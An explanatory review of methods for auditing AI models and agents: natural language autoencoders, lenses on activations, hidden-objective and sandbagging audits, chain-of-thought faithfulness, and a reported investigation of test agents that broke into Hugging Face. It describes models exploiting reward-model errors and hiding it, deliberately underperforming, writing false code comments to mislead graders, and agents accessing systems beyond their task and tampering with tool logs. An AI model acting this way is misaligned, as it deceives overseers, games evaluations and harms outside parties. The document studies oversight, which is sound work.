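One test used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the text for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, already mentioned "rabbit", which the model would go on to use as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text and changed related words to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the new ending used "mouse" or "house", although some of the lines made little sense. The text therefore reflected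 something that influenced the rhyme.

However, the loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. To check whether the copies were using a private code, they paraphrased the text and translated it into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the text's ordinary meaning.

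False claims are a bigger problem. The text for one historical passage named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned a passage's general theme rather than its details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check claims about a passage against the passage itself, but they had no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an operator would want.

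A critique on the Alignment Forum, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the initial summaries matter. Its experimenters trained one autoencoder on Claude's normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had written to be false. They then had a language model judge the claims against the passages:

| Initial summaries | Variance explained | Claims judged plausible after training |
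|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two reconstruct activations almost equally well, even though nearly everything the second one writes is wrong. A few true details may be enough to rebuild an activation. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary reached 0.67. The score therefore measures a kind of fidelity and is weak evidence of faithfulness.

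Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When every initial summary ended with a demand to destroy Carthage, that sentence soon disappeared because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. The experiments also used a small, older model and little data. According to the same critique, 64% of the claims that Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made about themes were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were. That autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.61), so a better reconstruction score is not a reason to trust one autoencoder more than another.

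### Representations a model can put into words

Readers of this kind assume that what matters in the activations can be put into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated how much of a model's activity takes that form. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the activations at one layer shifts the final layer, at the current token and all later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

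J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

The lens multiplies an activation by J and then applies the model's usual last step to rank the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the sentence, the lens ranked "nine" highly in the later layers and "seven" highly in still later layers, though neither word appeared in the output.

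To test whether these representations affect what the model reports, the researchers asked it to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped the direction for one item with the direction for another, such as "soccer" with "rugby". The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split each concept's full representation into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

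Without the readable part, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. This supports using the lens to look for unstated intermediate steps. It also means that the lens cannot show a great deal of the model's processing. In addition, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see a similar risk for their own method, which relies on words. It could miss a hidden trigger, for instance, because the model might be unable to put the trigger into words.

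### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set a harder, more realistic task than the secret-word tests, which require finding only one fact. They trained a Claude model to exploit errors in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Claude was first trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then learned to act on 47 of them. An investigator might easily notice that Claude added chocolate to recipes, but it was harder to find the objective that linked this habit to dozens of others.

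Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Four teams are too few to show which tool led to success, and the training data contained documents that revealed the objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with an automated investigator that had no access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the investigator found the objective in 12 to 15% of attempts with their method and in under 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as the chocolate, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

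This is a real gain on a difficult task, but the investigator still failed more than five times out of six. The researchers also read the layer where earlier work had located the concept of reward-model bias, guidance that an inspector of an unfamiliar model would lack. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer often included individual biases but never the idea behind them. When the investigator could search the early training data, which included the invented documents, a simple text search did well and the new method added nothing.

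*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had investigators look for models that deliberately did badly on ability tests, but the investigators could not reliably tell these models from weak ones. Probes showed some promise, but the people who trained the models could build in behaviour that made the probes give wrong results. Ordinary developers would not be trying to defeat the probes, although training that rewards concealment could have a similar effect.

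### Inspection before release

Since 2025, Anthropic has used these methods on its models before release and published some of the findings in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. In September 2025, researchers found representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to fake or suspicious scenarios. When they suppressed these representations during safety tests, the model behaved worse in some tests. Gurnee and colleagues report a similar result with their lens. If a model behaves well in a test partly because it recognises the test, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

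Researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 used natural language autoencoders to measure how often this recognition occurs without appearing in the model's writing. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the autoencoder's text for any of them treated the situation as a test. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, they flagged 16% of responses, none of which mentioned a test. They flagged 26% of responses to a widely used set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

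The researchers couldn't directly check what the model represented, so they tested whether the measure moved in the right direction. It rose when they added a direction for "this is a test" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. More realistic versions of the prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but not treating 16% as an estimate of how often the model recognises a test. In a test involving blackmail, the measure even fell below the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

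Other findings from the audit were easier to confirm. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's text referred to the user's supposed native language long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They searched the data and found foreign-language questions that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

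In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the calculator's result did. Agreement between two different methods is better evidence of the mechanism than a fluent explanation from either one.

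The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying case. The model had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. The autoencoder's text for the model's activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model had written nothing of the kind. Anyone could confirm that the line was false by reading the code, but the explanation of its purpose depends on the autoencoder.

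Anthropic built the models, the tools and most of these tests, and it chose which cases to publish. Outsiders can try the methods on open models, using code and trained autoencoders that the company has released, but they can't repeat the audits.

The amount of computation these readers need limits their use after release. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. A linear probe needs only one short calculation per activation. The warehouse firm could run probes on its scheduler all day and use the autoencoder only on activations from the few minutes before a collision.

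## What language-model agents say and record about their actions, from 2023

Probes and autoencoders need a model's activations, and a firm that rents a language model from a supplier usually can't get them. It gets text. Suppose the warehouse's scheduler is now an agent, a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, which are programs it can call to read messages, assign robots or change the timetable. At 14:02 it sends robot 12 round by aisle 9, and the supervisor wants to know why. She may have up to three texts:

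| Text | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Dock team reports a spill in aisle 7. Aisle 9 is clear." | What the model wrote before acting, including plans it had not yet carried out |
| Answer to a later question | "I chose aisle 9 because of the spill." | How the model accounts for the action when someone asks |
| Log of tool calls | Read 30 messages at 14:02:10; assigned robot 12 to aisle 9 at 14:02:14; robot accepted | Which actions the agent took, in what order, and what the tools returned |

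The tool log is the closest equivalent to MYCIN's history tree, but it contains no rules. It shows that the agent read 30 messages and then assigned aisle 9, but not which messages, if any, led to the assignment. Even as a list of actions, it is trustworthy only if it is written by software the agent can't alter.

The model uses its chain of thought as input when producing each further token, so what it has written can change what it does next. But it also uses everything else in its prompt, and it doesn't have to write down which parts had an effect. For example, if one of the 30 messages mentions that the manager likes aisle 9, that remark could determine the route even though the chain of thought cites only the spill.

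The later answer is the least closely connected to the action. The model writes it from the transcript, much as a colleague could, so it may only repeat the chain of thought in better prose.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers test chains of thought by planting remarks like the one about the manager. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging worked examples so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

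Those models had little training in reasoning at length. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two that had a great deal of it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and Young later used the same kinds of hint on 12 models whose parameters are public. The test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata.
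3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint's influence.

The faithfulness rate is

(changed answers whose chain acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all answers that the hint changed).

If a hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the chains acknowledge it, the rate is 25%.

| Model | Tested by | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
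| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | Young | 89.9% |

Young tested several models on 498 questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. A model's family and training were better predictors than its size of how often it acknowledged the hint, so a firm can't assume that a bigger model will explain its answers more fully.

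The rates also depend on how the chains are marked. When Young applied three marking methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggested an answer, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The figures from the two studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

Models leave out some influences far more than others. In Young's tests, chains of thought acknowledged hints based on consistency, such as an earlier answer, 35.5% of the time, and users' suggestions 53.9% of the time. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the scheduler followed this pattern, its chain of thought would probably mention a message telling it to break a safety rule, but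 not the manager's harmless preference.

Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so a long chain is not evidence of faithfulness. They also found that models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

A supervisor who reads only the final answer can miss references to the hint that appear in the chain of thought. Young searched for keywords that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A keyword search is weak evidence for suppression, since final answers are usually shorter and a chain can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered. But the difference is a good reason for a firm to keep the full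 reasoning and not only what users see.

A chain of thought is much better evidence about an influence when it mentions that influence than when it doesn't. If it cites the manager's remark, the supervisor can delete the remark, rerun the scheduler and see whether the route changes. She learns very little about whether the remark mattered if the chain leaves it out.

### Damaged chains and reversed questions

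Researchers also test models by altering the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the reasoning, the model probably didn't depend on that step. The answers depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others.

The result can be ambiguous. If the supervisor deletes the sentence about the spill from the scheduler's reasoning and the scheduler still chooses aisle 9, the sentence may not have affected the choice, or the scheduler may have read about the spill again in the original message. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports a broader objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

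A planted hint is also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with nothing added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. Asked whether aisle 7 is longer than aisle 9, the scheduler might measure both and answer yes. Asked whether aisle 9 is longer than aisle 7, it might count shelves instead and answer yes again. Each argument could look sound by itself, but a tendency to answer yes would better explain both answers. Models trained to reason did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

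### Training a model to explain itself

Asking the scheduler about its actions afterwards would be more useful if its answers could draw on information that an outsider can't get. Researchers call this introspection, and they disagree about whether language models can do it. A model may have privileged access to its own internals, or it may only be good at predicting how similar models behave.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained explainers on questions with known answers. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, removed the hint, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict these results.

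A second set of questions concerned activations. While the model completed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced some activations with those from the same sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and if so, to what. A prediction counted as correct only if it got both parts right:

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Replacing activations |
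|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The bottom row is relevant to an operator who simply asks the model what influenced its answer. Removing the hint changed roughly half of the answers, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. A supervisor who asked an ordinary scheduler whether the manager's remark had mattered would probably be told that it hadn't, whether or not it had.

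Li and colleagues take the gap between the first two rows as evidence of privileged access. Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation, which they also raise, that explainers do better when their activations are similar to those of the model they describe. When explainers had to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, its own copy scored 76.2 out of 100, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The difference between the two Llama models was not significant.

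Self-explanation also needed little training data. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. For the scheduler, engineers could delete one message at a time from a sample of past assignments, record which deletions changed the route, and train a copy on the results. The supervisor could then ask the copy which of the 30 messages determined robot 12's route, and confirm the answer with one rerun instead of 30.

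The hint experiment covered only the model's single most likely answer, without long reasoning or a sequence of tool calls. The trained copy is also technically a separate model from the one it explains. Li and colleagues warn that fluent self-descriptions could encourage overreliance, and want people to check them against more rigorous tests when the stakes are high.

### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

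The hint experiments may make chains of thought look worse than they are, because a hint is a small influence that a model can absorb without writing anything. In an ordinary language model, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than those layers can perform has to continue in the text. On a hard enough task, the chain of thought is therefore part of the calculation. Korbak and colleagues based their 2025 case for monitoring on this point. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper written in part by several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents.

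This argument changes what researchers need to measure, because a chain of thought can leave out many influences and still reveal the behaviour an overseer cares about. Young credits Baker and colleagues with separating this weaker property from a perfect record of the computation, and Meek and colleagues with introducing the term monitorability to distinguish it from faithfulness. Meek and colleagues found that monitorability varied sharply between model families, and that a chain could pass a faithfulness test and still leave out key factors.

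Operators can monitor a model's reasoning only as long as the model does its hard thinking in readable text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once, so a model can do more work before it writes anything. The safety experts in the article were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

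### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, alongside reports from two outside research organisations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done and why (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

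The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of an unauthorised message board on which roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's tool calls and full chain of thought. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

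They could not question the main model, or rerun it with a stated reason removed, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents on the board soon found another way to work out their flags, but about 700 of them still went on to attack Hugging Face, which is hard to understand from a log of their actions alone.

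The chains of thought show that the agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check. An investigator with only the tool log could easily have concluded that the agents were looking for the answers.

METR had AI agents sort the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several:

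| Motive in the chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In the same analysis, the main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, though METR thinks these two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help. They often recognised that it was outside their task, and one overrode this objection with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human,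 but none did so.

METR acknowledges that the counts are uncertain. Because the transcripts were often millions of tokens long, the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and they had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the attackers were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

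The figure of 97 is therefore much less certain than the general finding. Messages on the board, assignments between agents and the order of events also point to the scorer, and none of this evidence depends on a chain of thought being complete.

Even the tool logs needed checking, because in at least 96 transcripts agents had tampered with tool calls so that the record differed from what had happened. One log contains a command to print "REAL" followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it could have missed subtler ones. An outside record, such as Hugging Face's account of when it cut off access, is valuable because the agents had no part in writing it.

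The investigation explains the agents' actions in terms of their goals and beliefs, but not why training had produced a model that behaved this way. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but the origins of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

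### A standard record of what an agent did

The METR team had to reconstruct the time of each action because the transcripts gave only approximate times for the start and end of a run. A standard record would spare investigators this work.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, point out in *From Features to Actions* (2026) that most explanation methods relate one input to one output, but an agent succeeds or fails through a sequence of decisions. In a related survey, *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues list what may need explaining, including the agent's goals, beliefs, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, policies and outcomes. They also sort explanations by stage, from design to outcome, and by audience.

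Their Minimal Explanation Packet would combine the key evidence from all these stages into one record for auditors. For robot 12, it might contain the delivery deadline, the message about the spill, the planned route, the instructions in the agent's memory, the tool calls and the arrival time.

Such a packet would be easy to fill in for the nuclear-store rover, whose program keeps its beliefs as logical statements. A language model has no such list, so a person or another model would have to extract the scheduler's beliefs from its chain of thought. If the chain of thought omits the manager's remark, the packet will too. An auditor would therefore need to know which entries come from logs and which from the model's own text.

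Other proposals record less but are easier to verify. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, a draft at the internet standards body IETF, describes a record of a single action. The record would state whether the action was executed, blocked, denied, failed or timed out, which fixed rules the software checked, and whether a human was involved. It would also separate an attempt from an observed result, so the warehouse could tell "sent the command to shut the dock door" from "the sensor reported the door shut". Slides for an IETF working group propose a signed record of a whole session that would allow a full replay. A firm could remove an entry with personal data from this record and keep the rest.

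### Approved steps and unapproved results

A record of single actions can be accurate in every entry and still not show a fault that several actions cause together. Suppose the scheduler may park a robot in any marked bay if the supervisor approves. Over ten minutes, with her approval each time, it parks robot 3 by aisle 5, robot 8 by aisle 6 and robot 12 by aisle 7. The three robots together block every route to the fire exit, but each record shows only a permitted action, a confirmed result and a human decision.

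The rules applied to one bay at a time, so nobody had to approve that result, and nobody did. The supervisor may not have remembered the first robot when she approved the third. The records also leave out the bays the scheduler considered and rejected, and any plan that connected the three requests. To catch the problem, the software would have to check the state of the whole floor after every step.

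An instruction can also disappear during a task. Tech Policy Press describes a case where an agent's memory system dropped a constraint the user had set. Every later step can then pass its checks, because neither the agent's memory nor the log of that step contains the constraint. The record has to include the user's original instructions, stored where the agent's memory system can't edit them, so that an auditor can compare them with the agent's later actions.

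The same article argues that an instruction with no precise outcome grants a licence rather than defining a task. If the supervisor tells the scheduler to deliver 40 bins by six o'clock and keep the fire routes clear, an auditor can check the log against both conditions. But if she only says to keep things moving, the three parked robots break no instruction, and the auditor has to decide who was responsible for the fire exit.
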